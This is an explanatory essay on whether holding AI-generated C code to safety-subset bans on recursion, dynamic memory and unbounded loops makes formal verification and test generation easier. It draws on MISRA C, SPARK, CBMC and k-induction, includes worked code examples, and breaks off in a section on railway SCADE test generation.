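# Restricting AI-Generated Code to a Safety Subset: Effects on Verification and Test Generation

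## What the safety subsets forbid, and how programs are checked

A safety subset is a programming language with some features forbidden by a coding standard or a tool to make programs safer or easier to analyse. Engineers have written software for aircraft, trains and cars in such subsets since the 1990s. Three rules recur in these subsets. A function may not call itself, directly or through other functions (no recursion). The program may not request memory while it runs, or at least not after start-up (no dynamic memory allocation). Every loop must have a fixed upper limit on its number of iterations.

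Large language models, alone or as part of coding agents, now write source code too. If that code had to obey the same bans, tools might prove more about it and generate better tests. How much this would help depends on what each subset forbids and what each checking method needs from a program, and the bans do not always meet those needs.

The C function below breaks all three bans. It collects sensor readings until a special value, END, marks the end of the batch, then returns them as a linked list, in which each record holds the address of the next.

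```c
struct reading { int value; struct reading *next; };

struct reading *collect(void)
{
    struct reading *r = malloc(sizeof *r);            /* dynamic memory */
    while (!sensor_ready()) { }                       /* loop without a limit */
    r->value = sensor_read();
    r->next = (r->value == END) ? NULL : collect();   /* recursion */
    return r;
}
```

In a brake controller this code can fail in several ways. A sensor that goes silent leaves the program in the `while` loop for ever. A sensor that never sends END makes the function call itself until the stack, the memory that holds the local data of every unfinished call, runs out. And `malloc`, the C library's allocator, may find no free memory and return a null pointer, through which the function then tries to write. A compliant rewrite looks like this:

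```c
#define MAX_READINGS 64
#define MAX_POLLS    1000

static int readings[MAX_READINGS];      /* size fixed when the program is built */

int collect(void)                       /* number of readings, or -1 on failure */
{
    for (int n = 0; n < MAX_READINGS; n++) {
        int polls = 0;
        while ((polls < MAX_POLLS) && !sensor_ready()) { polls++; }
        if (polls == MAX_POLLS) { return -1; }        /* the sensor stayed silent */
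        readings[n] = sensor_read();
        if (readings[n] == END) { return n; }
    }
    return -1;                          /* more readings than places */
}
```

A reader can now work out the worst case by hand: storage for 64 integers, one stack frame for the function itself, and at most 64,000 polls of the sensor. But somebody has to choose 64 and 1000 and decide what the caller does with a result of −1. The rewrite is still wrong if real batches run to 80 readings, even though it obeys every ban.

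### Which document forbids what

*The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006) lists ten rules for safety-critical C, starting with the three bans. Holzmann, who led a software reliability group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, kept the list short because most coding standards had well over a hundred rules, which developers largely ignored and tools could not check.

His reasons are about what a tool can prove. A program's call graph has an arrow from each function to every function it calls. Without recursion the graph is acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to its start, and an analyser can use this to prove limits on stack use and the length of executions. The loop rule requires that a checking tool can trivially prove a limit on a loop's iterations from the source code alone. If it can't, the loop breaks the rule even if it would always stop. The rule is reversed for loops that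 should run forever, such as the one in a process scheduler, and a tool should be able to prove that they never end.

Dynamic allocation is banned for two reasons. Allocators often behave unpredictably, which can hurt performance, and programmers make familiar mistakes with them, such as forgetting to free memory or using it after freeing it. The ban also complements the ban on recursion. Without the heap (the region from which `malloc` draws), a program can claim new memory only on the stack, and without recursion, a tool can calculate how deep the stack will get. Holzmann allows allocation during initialisation. His only evidence that the rules work was "encouraging results" from experimental use at the laboratory, and he gave no figures.

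MISRA C, the best-known subset of C, contains two of the three bans. It began in the car industry in 1998 and has since spread to rail, aerospace and medical devices. The current version is MISRA C:2025, according to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*. It contains 223 guidelines, according to *MISRA* (Banks, 2025), training slides by the chairman of the working group responsible for it. *MISRA C 2025*, a list of the guidelines by the checking-tool vendor SciTools, gives the text of both bans. Rule 17.2 forbids functions from calling themselves, "either directly or indirectly". Rule 21.3 forbids the standard library's allocation and deallocation functions, and Directive 4.12 forbids dynamic memory allocation altogether.

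No guideline on that list sets a general limit on loop iterations. The loop rules forbid floating-point loop counters and invariant controlling expressions, and they require `for` loops to be "well-formed". The endless wait for the sensor in the first version of `collect` breaks none of these rules. The 2025 revision did not add a general limit. LDRA's *MISRA C 2025* (2025), an overview by another tool vendor, lists four new guidelines, which cover definitions in header files, external declarations, comparisons of pointers with null, and reads from unions.

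The two bans that MISRA C does contain also allow exceptions. AdaCore's *MISRA C*, which gives the category of each guideline, marks both Rule 17.2 and Rule 21.3 as "required", the middle category. A project may deviate from a required guideline if it documents and justifies the deviation, but it may not deviate from a mandatory one. A project can therefore claim compliance even if its program contains a recursive function. The same table marks the ban on `malloc` as decidable and the ban on recursion as undecidable, meaning that no tool can give the right answer for every program. A tool can find calls to `malloc` by searching for the name. Recursion is harder to detect because a function can call itself through a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of the function to be called. Holzmann forbids function pointers partly for this reason, but MISRA C has no general ban on them.

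MISRA (2025) maps its guidelines to a public catalogue of software weaknesses. It lists the ban on dynamic allocation as a protection against memory leaks, double frees and uses of memory after its release. None of the three bans addresses integer overflow. For that weakness, MISRA cites only a general directive to minimise run-time failures, and it grades the coverage as weak.

DO-178C, the guidance regulators apply to airborne software, requires developers to define a coding standard and show that their source code follows it, but does not prescribe one. A team may adopt MISRA C or its C++ counterpart, or write its own standard, so the three bans bind an aircraft project only if the chosen standard includes them. DO-178C also requires reviewers to consider stack use and worst-case execution time, which gives teams a practical reason to adopt the bans.

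Rail works in much the same way. Verifysoft, a vendor of testing tools, says on its page *Rail* that the standard EN 50716 requires code coverage analysis and the use of programming standards "like MISRA". According to the same page, EN 50716 has replaced EN 50128:2011, under which much existing signalling software was certified, and EN 50657:2017, which covered software on board trains. Older studies of railway software refer to EN 50128, but the change of number does not affect their findings about the code.

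### Model-written code under MISRA C

Conventional code generators were producing C for safety-critical systems long before language models were. An engineer draws a control system as a diagram in a language such as Simulink or SCADE, and the generator translates the diagram into C. SCADE's generated code obeys limits stricter than the three bans. MISRA relaxes some guidelines for code generated from diagrams, on the grounds that some of them exist only to protect human readers. For example, Jill Britton, director of compliance at the tool supplier Perforce, told Flaherty in *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* that rules against mixing up the letter l with the digit 1 serve no purpose in code "that is never read or modified by a human". These relaxations moved into a separate document with the 2025 edition.

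MISRA's relaxed categories do not apply to model-written code. Rozenau (2025), in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, reports that MISRA holds the output of language models to the same standard as human-written code because they lack the deterministic guarantees of a conventional generator, and that static analysis, peer review and unit testing are mandatory for it. Rozenau belongs to the MISRA working group and works for Parasoft, which sells a MISRA checker. Parasoft's own announcement, *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard* (DevOps Digest, 2025), is slightly softer, describing the use of the relaxed categories for AI-generated code as "not recommended".

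Both accounts come from one vendor, and MISRA does not settle the point in its freely available papers. Banks's July 2025 slides list the published plan for relaxing guidelines on automatically generated code but do not mention language models. Britton, speaking at the launch, treated the matter as open, saying people were worried about AI generation, "what to do about that and how it will evolve". Still, the reported position fits MISRA's definitions. In the introduction to its guidelines for automatic code generation, MISRA (2025) defines a generator as a tool that translates from a modelling language into a target language, and compares the process to compilation. An English prompt is not a program in a modelling language, and the same prompt can yield different code on different days.

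Engineers can also run the diagram as a simulation and test the generated code against it. MISRA notes that the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 requires back-to-back testing of generated code, in which engineers run the same test cases on the diagram and the C code and compare the results. The diagram serves as the test oracle, which determines the correct output for a given input. A developer who uses a language model needs a different oracle, because a prompt can't be run as a simulation.

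In practice, the decision changes little about the bans. Rozenau describes the relaxations as applying to certain advisory guidelines, the weakest category. The bans on recursion and dynamic memory are not advisory, so if that description is complete, the bans apply to both conventional generators and language models.

### SPARK, a subset chosen for proof

SPARK's designers chose their subset of Ada based on what a prover could handle. In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of Southampton had some success verifying a subset of Pascal, then moved on to Ada, a language designed for large, long-lived and often embedded systems. They removed everything whose meaning the language definition left open. They also removed side effects in functions, so that evaluating an expression could not change the program's data. AdaCore, which develops the current tools, lists railway signalling, avionics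 and air traffic control among SPARK's uses.

A SPARK programmer attaches contracts to the code. A precondition states what must hold when a caller invokes a function, and a postcondition states what the function then guarantees. GNATprove checks the code against these contracts without running it. Projects can choose how much to prove. At the lower end, they prove that the code has no run-time errors, meaning it never overflows, reads outside an array or uses uninitialised data. This does not show that the code computes the right result. At the upper end, they prove that the code fully meets a formal specification, which is a precise statement of what it should do.

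SPARK excluded pointers until 2019, when it began to allow them under an ownership rule that its designers took from Rust. Only one object at a time may read or change data through a given pointer, and an assignment transfers that right. Simple lists and trees satisfy the rule, but a doubly linked list breaks it because two neighbours would both point to the same record. The programmer frees memory by hand, and the tool checks that nothing leaks. SPARK also allows recursion if the programmer names a quantity that shrinks with every call, so that the prover can show that the calls end. For a function that walks down a list, that quantity can be the rest of the list. The first version of `collect` has no such quantity, because the number of calls depends on when END arrives from the sensor.

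A SPARK program may therefore break all three bans and still be fully proved. Teams that also want the bans can enforce them with an Ada compiler directive that switches off individual features. If a language model's SPARK code verifies well, that may be due to the contracts, the ownership rule or the strict types, so the result is not direct evidence that the three bans help.

### How the checking works

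Five techniques recur in the research on this question. They require quite different things from the code, as the two versions of `collect` illustrate.

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of concrete inputs. When it reaches a branch, such as the comparison of a reading with END, it follows both sides and records the condition that leads to each. At the end of a path, a program called a solver searches for values that satisfy all the recorded conditions, and any solution is a test input that drives the code down that path. The method is practical only if the number of paths is manageable. The first version of `collect` has infinitely many, one for each combination of batch length and wait lengths. The loop limits in the rewrite make the number finite, but it still exceeds 10¹⁹² if the sensor may be ready or not at every poll. If the tester replaces the sensor with a stand-in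 that is always ready, 65 paths remain.

A bounded model checker translates all executions up to a set length into one logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any of them violates a stated property, such as never writing outside an array. To build the formula, it copies each loop body a fixed number of times, called the unwinding bound. The checker can cover every execution only if each loop has a limit that the bound can reach. With a bound of 5, it would examine only the first five readings of a batch and miss an error at the fortieth. No bound is large enough to cover every execution of the first version. For the rewrite, bounds of 64 for the outer loop and 1000 for the inner one are enough, though the formula then contains 64,000 copies of the inner loop body.

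Deductive verification proves that code meets its contract for all inputs. The tool turns the program and contract into proof obligations, logical statements that automatic provers must each prove. For the rewritten `collect`, a postcondition might be that if the result is some n other than −1, then entry n of the array equals END and no earlier entry does. To prove this, the tool needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass. Here the invariant is that all entries before the current one differ from END. The prover shows that the invariant holds on the first pass and that each pass preserves it. The proof would be no longer if the loop limit were 64 million instead of 64. Deductive verification therefore needs contracts and invariants far more than it needs loop limits, although GNATprove can skip the invariant for a short loop by unrolling it. It also needs to rule out two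 names referring to the same piece of memory, which the three bans don't prevent.

Abstract interpretation is a form of static analysis, which examines code without executing it. It replaces exact values with descriptions that cover them, such as ranges. Inside the outer loop of the rewrite, the analyser computes that `n` lies between 0 and 63, which shows that every access to the 64-element array stays within bounds. Because the descriptions can include values that never occur, an alarm may be false, but if a sound analyser raises no alarm, the error it checks for cannot occur. It can handle loops without a limit by widening its ranges until further passes add nothing new. It works best on code whose memory it can describe precisely, such as a fixed array. With a linked list of unknown length, it has to combine many records into one vague description, which causes more false alarms.

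Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) measures how thoroughly tests exercise a program's decisions, but it does not prove the program correct. A decision is a whole true-or-false expression that controls which code runs, and conditions are its parts. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. The decision in the rewrite's inner loop, `(polls < MAX_POLLS) && !sensor_ready()`, has two conditions, so the tests must cover three cases: both true, only the first true, and the first false. Two test runs are enough, one with the sensor ready immediately and one with it still not ready at the polling limit. DO-178C requires MC/DC for the most critical class of airborne software. A table that Verifysoft reproduces for the superseded rail standard EN 50657 highly recommends branch coverage and compound-condition coverage at the two highest of four safety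 integrity levels.

MC/DC requires conditions that a test can vary one at a time, and the three bans don't directly affect that. They may help indirectly, because a tool that generates tests for MC/DC can use symbolic execution or bounded model checking to find the inputs. Such a tool will find an input that fills all 64 places of the array without an END among them and record that `collect` then returns −1, but whether −1 is correct depends on the specification.

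## What theory says the bans make easier to analyse

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The essay *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* explains that, as a result, no tool can decide in general whether a program ever reaches a given state, such as one in which it writes outside an array. Such a tool could solve the halting problem by checking whether a program reaches its final state. Rice's theorem extends this limit to every question about what a program computes, except questions with the same answer for all programs.

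These results concern the set of all programs. A tool may still answer every question correctly for a restricted class of programs, and the three bans define such a class. How much a ban helps depends on which ban it is and what question the tool has to answer.

### Loops with a limit fixed on entry

In 1967 Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, studied a language with almost nothing in it. Its instructions copy one register to another, add one to a register or set it to zero. A pair of markers, LOOP X and END, repeats whatever stands between them as many times as the number in X on entry. Changing X inside the loop does not change the count, so this program doubles X and stops:

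```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

Every program in the language stops, whatever its input. As a result, the language cannot express every computable function, but it can express addition, exponentiation, the x-th prime and nearly anything else a control program might need.

A program that always stops may still take impractically long. Meyer and Ritchie bounded the running time using the program's length and how deeply its loops are nested. With one level of loops, the bound comes from repeated doubling, with two from repeated use of 2ˣ, and with three from exponential towers of x twos. They remarked that a program that needs the bound for seven levels would outlast the Milky Way on inputs above two, so it "might just as well contain an infinite loop".

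Holzmann's loop rule requires a constant limit on iterations, which is stricter than requiring the count to be fixed on entry. Three nested loops of at most 100 iterations each execute the innermost body at most a million times for any input. The weaker rule would allow a loop to run `n` times where `n` comes from a sensor, and a 32-bit `n` can exceed two billion.

Other questions remain undecidable even when termination is guaranteed. Meyer and Ritchie proved that no algorithm can tell whether a program with loops nested three or more deep runs much faster than its nesting suggests. *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970) showed that no algorithm can decide whether two loop programs nested two deep compute the same function, although one exists for programs nested one deep. Both results depend on registers that hold integers of any size, which C does not have, so the second does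 not rule out an algorithm for confirming that a compliant rewrite of a C program behaves like the original.

### Finitely many states

A C program with fixed-width variables, no heap and no recursion uses a fixed amount of memory, so it has finitely many states, where a state consists of the values of all variables and the current position in the code. A tool could in principle follow the program from every starting state until it stops or a state repeats, which makes termination, equivalence and the reachability of an error decidable. Listing the states is impractical, however, because even the array of 64 integers of 32 bits in the compliant version of `collect` has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible contents.

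For a control program that runs indefinitely, the heap ban is the main reason analysis is decidable. With an unlimited heap, a program could build an ever longer linked list and use it as the tape of a Turing machine, which would make halting undecidable again. Real heaps are finite, but their size depends on the machine and does not appear in the source code.

A tool can decide which lines a recursive program can reach, provided that all the program's variables have finitely many values, even though an unlimited call stack gives the program infinitely many states. In *Analysis of Boolean Programs*, Godefroid and Yannakakis worked out the computational complexity of this problem for programs with only true-or-false variables. A group of these variables can represent any fixed-width integer.

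| Program, with finitely many values per variable | Worst-case cost of deciding whether it reaches a given line |
|---|---|
| Recursion and loops | EXPTIME-complete |
| Loops, no recursion | PSPACE-complete |
| Neither loops nor recursion | PSPACE-complete |
| Neither loops nor recursion, and call depth below a constant | NP-complete |

EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but all known methods may still take exponential time. For NP-complete problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and modern solvers can handle many large instances. *The Complexity of Finite Memory Programs with Recursion*, a report from the 1970s, found that analysing a program whose memory size can be determined from its text takes at least exponential time if the program uses recursion.

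The third row of the table covers programs without loops or recursion, which can still take a very long time to run. In a chain of forty functions where each calls the next one twice, the last function runs 2³⁹ times, or about 550 billion. None of the three bans excludes such a program, and Godefroid and Yannakakis used this structure in their proof.

Their results also bear on bounded model checking, which translates a program into propositional logic (true-or-false variables joined by *and*, *or* and *not*). Programs with no loops and a limited call depth have an exact translation of moderate size. For non-recursive programs in general, an exact translation may be exponentially larger than the program. A program whose loops have constant limits joins the first group only after a tool copies out each loop body once per iteration, and those copies count towards the program's size. Three nested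 loops of 1000 iterations each turn a few lines of source into a billion copies of the innermost body.

### A loop of sixteen iterations

The function below obeys all three bans. A control program calls it once per execution cycle, in which the program reads its inputs, computes its outputs and updates the data it keeps for the next cycle. The function counts how many of sixteen sensors read high and stores the count in a table.

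```c
#define SENSORS 16

static unsigned history[16];     /* the program uses only places 0 to 9 */
static unsigned slot = 0;        /* where the next count goes */

void step(const int reading[SENSORS])
{
    unsigned high = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < SENSORS; i++) {
        if (reading[i] > 900) { high++; }
    }
    history[slot] = high;
    slot++;
    if (slot == 10) { slot = 0; }
}
```

Symbolic execution splits at the `if` inside the loop because any reading may be above or below 900. The number of paths therefore doubles with each iteration, reaching 2¹⁶ = 65,536 after the sixteenth. The loop condition adds no paths because `i` has a known value on every path, and the final `if` adds none either. Each path splits another 65,536 ways in the next cycle, so ten cycles give 2¹⁶⁰ paths, roughly 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. An engine that finished a billion paths per second would need about 5 × 10³¹ years.

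This growth, called path explosion, is the main obstacle to symbolic execution. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) states that n branches that depend on the input can produce up to 2ⁿ paths. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) names loops and function calls as the main sources of path explosion, and notes that a loop whose condition depends on the input can produce infinitely many paths. The loop ban removes the infinite case but does not reduce the number of paths through the sixteen independent branches.

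Much research therefore goes into choosing which paths to explore first. *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to mark suspicious lines in C and C++ programs, then steered the symbolic execution engine KLEE towards them. The engine stayed in loops that contained marked lines and left other loops as soon as it could. It found 87 distinct violations, 24.3% more than EMPC, an earlier method for ordering paths. Exploring paths in a better order finds more bugs in the same time, but it doesn't reduce the number of paths, so a complete check of ten cycles is no easier.

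Test generation may not need a complete check. A single call with some readings above 900 and some below takes the branch inside the loop both ways. Branches that depend on stored data are harder to cover. A tool must explore ten cycles to reach the point where `slot` returns to 0. For programs like this, the rail test generator in the next section limits how many cycles it explores.

Bounded model checking avoids listing the paths. *Symbolic Computation via Program Transformation* (2018) describes the difference in the case of CBMC, a widely used bounded model checker for C, which keeps one formula for the whole set of reachable states. After each copy of the loop body, the formula merges the two outcomes of the branch into one equation:

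high₁ = high₀ + 1 if reading[0] > 900, otherwise high₀

One call needs sixteen such equations and ten cycles need 160, whereas symbolic execution of ten cycles has 2¹⁶⁰ paths. The problem given to the solver still contains all these combinations, and in the worst case solving it takes exponential time. In practice, the solver often uses one failed combination to rule out many others.

The tool also has to know that sixteen copies are enough. Diffblue's *CProver manual*, the documentation for CBMC, explains how it checks this. CBMC replaces the loop with nested `if` statements, one around each copy of the body. After the last copy it can insert an unwinding assertion, which states that the loop condition is now false. If the solver proves that assertion, no execution needs another iteration, and the formula covers every run of the loop. If the assertion fails, the bound was too small and bugs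 may lie beyond it. (The limit a user types in is one higher than the number of iterations, because the program tests the condition once more before it leaves. The loop in `step` needs 17.)

For a loop like this, CBMC works out the limit itself. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) gives an example where it can't, a binary search through 16 elements written as `while (low < high)`. The number of iterations depends on the data, and CBMC's built-in simplifier finds no limit. With a bound of 6 supplied by hand, CBMC proves both the unwinding assertion and the safety of every array access. The loop would probably fail Holzmann's rule because the limit is not trivial to prove, yet the check is complete. The benefit of the rule is that nobody has to guess a bound such as 6.

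That example also shows that code can pass a check and still return wrong results. The code moves to the lower half of the array when the middle element is smaller than the target, which is right only if the array is in descending order. On an ascending array, it would miss most elements. CBMC reports success either way because the user asked it to check only array bounds and iterations.

CBMC can look for bugs in a program with an unbounded loop, but it cannot prove that there are none. A small change to the loop condition can make such a proof possible. In an example from *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a tutorial for another verifier, adding the condition `x < 3` to a loop lets bounded model checking prove the program safe after two complete unrollings.

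CBMC unrolls recursive calls in the same way as loops, so a recursive function with a known maximum depth is in principle no harder to analyse than a loop with a known limit. Tool builders still treat functions without the banned features as the easy case. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents apply a bounded model checker to large programs, some of them model-written. A fixed rule includes a called function's body directly in the formula if the function is small, local to its file and free of loops, allocation, recursion and calls through function pointers. For other functions, an agent decides whether to include the body or replace it with a contract. The rule matches the theory, although it is a design choice rather than a measurement.

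### The outer loop never ends

The check of `step` is complete for one call, but its result depends on the value of `slot` when the call begins. If the tool starts from 0, it verifies only the first cycle. If it allows any value, it reports that `history[slot]` may write outside the array, for example when `slot` is 20, a value `slot` never takes.

Copying out more cycles does not solve this. A controller that runs 100 cycles a second completes 2.88 million on an eight-hour flight, which would require 46 million copies of the loop body, and later flights would add more. The outer loop has to run for ever, so Holzmann reversed his rule for such loops.

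Proof by induction covers all the cycles at once. The property to prove is that `slot` is below 16 at the start of every cycle. The base case holds because `slot` starts at 0. In the inductive step, the tool assumes that the property holds at the start of an arbitrary cycle and tries to prove it for the next. This step fails because the assumption allows `slot` to be 15, a value the program never reaches, and from 15 the program would move to 16.

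A method called *k*-induction assumes more. Beyer, Dangl and Wendler (2015), in *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants*, write the rule, for a property P and cycles numbered from 0, as follows:

if P(0), …, P(k−1) all hold, and for every n the truth of P(n), …, P(n+k−1) implies P(n+k), then P(n) holds for every n.

Both halves are bounded model checking problems, so a tool like CBMC can solve them if the body of the outer loop is bounded. For `step`, the proof still fails with k = 6, because a run with `slot` going from 10 to 15 satisfies the property six times and then reaches 16. The proof succeeds with k = 7, because the run would need an earlier cycle that leads to 10, and no value does, since the program goes from 9 back to 0.

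Plain *k*-induction fails for every *k* if the program stores a count only when fresh readings have arrived and otherwise leaves `slot` unchanged. The value can then stay at 15 for any number of cycles before it moves to 16. The tool needs an extra fact, the inductive invariant that `slot` is always below 10. This is true at the start, and if it is true in one cycle, it is true in the next. The original property follows from this invariant.

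According to *Software Verification with PDR* (2019), *k*-induction alone often cannot prove safety properties of software for any *k*. One example is a four-state machine in a loop that may stop after any number of iterations. The proof fails for every *k* because the tool checks runs that begin with a negative state number. A lightweight analysis of value ranges shows that the number is at least 1, and the proof then succeeds at *k* = 4. Beyer and colleagues also found that an early version of the verifier ESBMC, which avoided the need for invariants by keeping the initial values of most variables in the inductive step, declared a faulty program correct.

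ESBMC now looks for value ranges as well. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) report in *ESBMC* that this let the tool prove up to 7% more programs correct with *k*-induction. ESBMC can also take candidate invariants from a language model, but uses them only after a solver has confirmed them. Later case reports describe agents that prove loop invariants themselves.

How the programmer writes the code also affects how easy the property is to prove. If the last line of `step` tested `slot >= 10` instead of `slot == 10`, any value from 9 to 15 would return to 0 in the next cycle. The simplest form of induction would then prove the property without an invariant or a larger k, even in the version that sometimes leaves `slot` unchanged. The two tests behave identically in every real run, and both comply with all three bans.

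Westhofen, Berger and Katoen (2020), in *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code*, measured how much the outer loop matters. They used two prototype features from Ford, one that decides when to open and close a car's driveline and one that controls an electronic clutch. The code, about 1,400 and 2,500 lines of C, was generated from Simulink diagrams. Each program has one endless main loop with a strictly bounded body, as the loop rule requires. Nearly all of the 179 requirements were invariants.

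Eleven open-source verifiers each had two hours of processor time per requirement, and none settled more than 20% of the requirements. Plain CBMC was among the best, at roughly 20%. Westhofen and colleagues added *k*-induction to CBMC with a simple program transformation, raising its share to 63%. Their extension works only on programs with a single unbounded loop whose body is bounded, so the restriction on inner loops made the gain possible. BTC EmbeddedValidator, a commercial tool tailored to such code, settled 80%.

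The study covers only two programs and tools from 2019, and no language model wrote any of the code. Still, the experiment isolates the effect of the method well, because the underlying checker stayed the same. The code's easy-to-analyse shape was not enough for verification to succeed throughout. The verifiers ran out of time or memory on many requirements, and several crashed or malfunctioned. Godefroid and Yannakakis found that analysis takes much less computation when functions share only a little data, but these programs shared too much to benefit, with 273 and 775 global variables.

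### Arithmetic, concurrency and hardware

Even a function with no loops can be wrong or hard to analyse. Kroening and colleagues begin their introduction to CBMC with a function that returns the absolute value of an integer. Run without options, CBMC reports success because it has nothing to check. With the overflow check switched on, it finds in about four milliseconds that the function fails for −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart does not fit in 32 bits. The bans make properties easier to check, but someone still has to choose which properties to check.

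Multiplication can greatly increase the computation a solver needs. If a function multiplies two inputs and compares the product with a constant, a solver has to factor the constant to find two inputs, both larger than one, whose product equals it. Over integers of unlimited size, no algorithm can decide in general whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, so even questions about programs without loops can be undecidable. With fixed-width integers, these questions are decidable but can still take a lot of computation to answer.

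Floating-point numbers, which control software uses for speeds, torques and angles, are harder still to analyse. A tool can translate each operation into individual bits, but Dantas and colleagues say that adding two 64-bit numbers then produces thousands of logical clauses. Solvers with built-in rules for floating-point arithmetic do better, and ESBMC uses them by default where it can. Westhofen and colleagues say their automotive code was so challenging partly because it used floating-point variables extensively.

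Concurrency also multiplies the number of executions. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders. An interrupt has the same effect, even on a processor with no threads, because it can suspend the main program at almost any point. The loop ban limits how many steps each thread takes but does not restrict their order. The ban on recursion helps more here than it does for a single thread, because no algorithm can decide which lines two recursive threads reach if they share variables. Their two stacks together can simulate a Turing machine's tape. Banning recursion makes the problem finite again.

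The number of possible thread interleavings may still be far too large to check in full, so ESBMC limits how many times execution switches from one thread to another. Dantas and colleagues say that most races and deadlocks show up after few switches, which is a good reason to check executions with few switches first. However, a proof with a limit of three switches does not rule out a fault that needs four.

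A proved unwinding assertion gives the largest number of iterations, which the CBMC manual describes as a "high-level worst-case execution time". But an engineer who has to meet a deadline needs a time in microseconds, which depends partly on the processor's cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. An access takes far less time when its data is in the cache. Monniaux (2022), in *The complexity gap in the static analysis of cache accesses*, studied how hard it is to predict exactly which accesses will find their data there. The problem is NP-complete if the cache always discards the data that has gone unused for longest. For three other common policies it is PSPACE-complete, rising to EXPTIME-complete when the program contains procedure calls. The choice of processor can therefore affect the difficulty of the analysis as much as the presence of recursion does, and no coding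 standard for C covers it.

### Rebuilding a banned feature inside the rules

A programmer who needs recursion or a heap can usually build a replacement from the remaining features. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give an extreme example that works for any program. The programmer numbers the statements, keeps the number of the next one in a variable, and writes one loop that executes whichever statement the variable selects. The result has no other loops and no function calls, and computes the same thing as the original. Meyer and Ritchie used a similar construction in 1967, with flags to select the next instruction and a fixed count for the loop. If the count is a large enough constant, the rewritten program obeys the loop rule, but an analyser gets one huge loop body and has to recover the original order of the statements from the possible values of a variable.

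In a more ordinary replacement, a function adds up the values in a tree whose records each refer to up to two others.

```c
#define NODES 64
#define NONE  (-1)

struct node { int value; int left; int right; };
static struct node pool[NODES];            /* replaces the heap */

int sum(int root)
{
    int stack[NODES];                      /* replaces the call stack */
    int top = 0;
    int total = 0;
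    if (root != NONE) { stack[top++] = root; }
    for (int n = 0; (n < NODES) && (top > 0); n++) {
        int i = stack[--top];
        total += pool[i].value;
        if (pool[i].left  != NONE) { stack[top++] = pool[i].left; }
        if (pool[i].right != NONE) { stack[top++] = pool[i].right; }
    }
    return total;
}
```

A recursive version would need one main line, which returns the record's value plus the sums of its two subtrees. The proof follows the same structure, with the verifier assuming that the two inner calls meet their contract and checking that the outer call then does too. For the version with an explicit stack, somebody has to supply a non-obvious loop invariant, which is that the running total plus the sums of all the subtrees whose roots are still on the stack equals the sum of the whole tree.

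Abstract interpretation also loses precision when the array replaces real function calls. An analyser can summarise each function and match every return to its call, but it typically merges all the entries of `stack` into one range, 0 to 63, which loses the link between each entry and its part of the tree.

The rewrite helps because memory use is now fixed and a stack overflow is an ordinary array error, which most tools check for. To rule out that error, a tool must establish that the records form a tree. If both links of the root point back to the root, each pass removes one entry from the stack and adds two, and the sixty-fourth pass writes outside the array. If only one link points back, the loop reaches its limit and `sum` returns a wrong total without warning. The recursive version would have exhausted the stack and probably crashed, which is easier to notice in a test.

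The improvement from EXPTIME to PSPACE in the table comes from the limit on depth, not from writing the code this way. A recursive function that provably never goes deeper than 64 calls would also use bounded memory, but a ban on recursion rejects it.

Replacing the heap has a larger drawback, because the tools lose checks they already had. When a program calls `malloc`, CBMC treats each block of memory as a separate object. It can report an access outside the block, a use of an invalid pointer, and a block that the program can no longer reach. In the pool, all 64 records belong to one array that exists for as long as the program runs. If one part of the program releases record 12 but keeps its index, and the pool then gives that record to another part, the first part can then overwrite the second part's data. Every index is between 0 and 63, so no array check fails. The tools also don't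 report a leak if the program fails to release records, although the pool will eventually run out.

The leaks, double frees and uses after release that MISRA's ban targets can thus all recur in a pool, where standard checks do not recognise them. An ownership rule like SPARK's does not help either, because it governs pointers and the pool returns plain integers. MISRA's Directive 4.12 arguably covers hand-made pools too, but a tool would not recognise this one, because the code never calls `malloc` and `pool` looks like any other array of records.

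Programmers can restore some of the protection by adding a counter to each record, although none of the three bans requires it. The counter goes up whenever the program releases the record, and each reference stores the value the counter had when the program obtained that reference. An assertion can compare the two values before every access, which lets a bounded model checker look for a use after release again. The check adds variables and makes the formula larger.

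## Test generation measured on railway software

The most direct evidence on whether the bans help tools generate tests comes from software for Italian high-speed trains. Rete Ferroviaria Italiana (RFI), the public company that manages Italy's railway infrastructure, was developing an on-board signalling unit that receives messages from transponders on the track and from radio control centres, informs the driver and applies the brakes in an emergency. Kurian, Braione and colleagues tried three test generators on 37 programs from this unit, all of which obey the three bans, in *Automated Test Case Generation for Safety-Critical Software in Scade* (2023).

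A year earlier, Kurian, Briola and colleagues (2022) explained in *Automatically Generating Test Cases for Safety-Critical Software via Symbolic Execution* why they expected this to work. Symbolic execution struggles with path explosion, inputs that contain pointers to data of unknown shape, and conditions too hard for the solver. They hypothesized that all three problems are milder in safety-critical code, because its languages and coding standards forbid many of the features that cause them.

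### From a diagram to a test

RFI's engineers write their programs in SCADE, a diagram language sold by Ansys. A program is a state machine or a network of blocks that pass values to each other, and it runs in cycles. SCADE's code generator, KCG, translates the diagram into an equivalent C function, and each call of that function performs one cycle.

The C code obeys the three bans and several rules that go beyond them:

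- The code conforms to MISRA C:2012 and has no undefined behaviour.
- Expressions have no side effects.
- There is no pointer arithmetic, and no two names refer to the same memory.
- Array indices depend only on values that KCG knows when it generates the code, and they always stay within the array.
- No record contains a pointer to another record of its kind, so there are no linked lists or trees.

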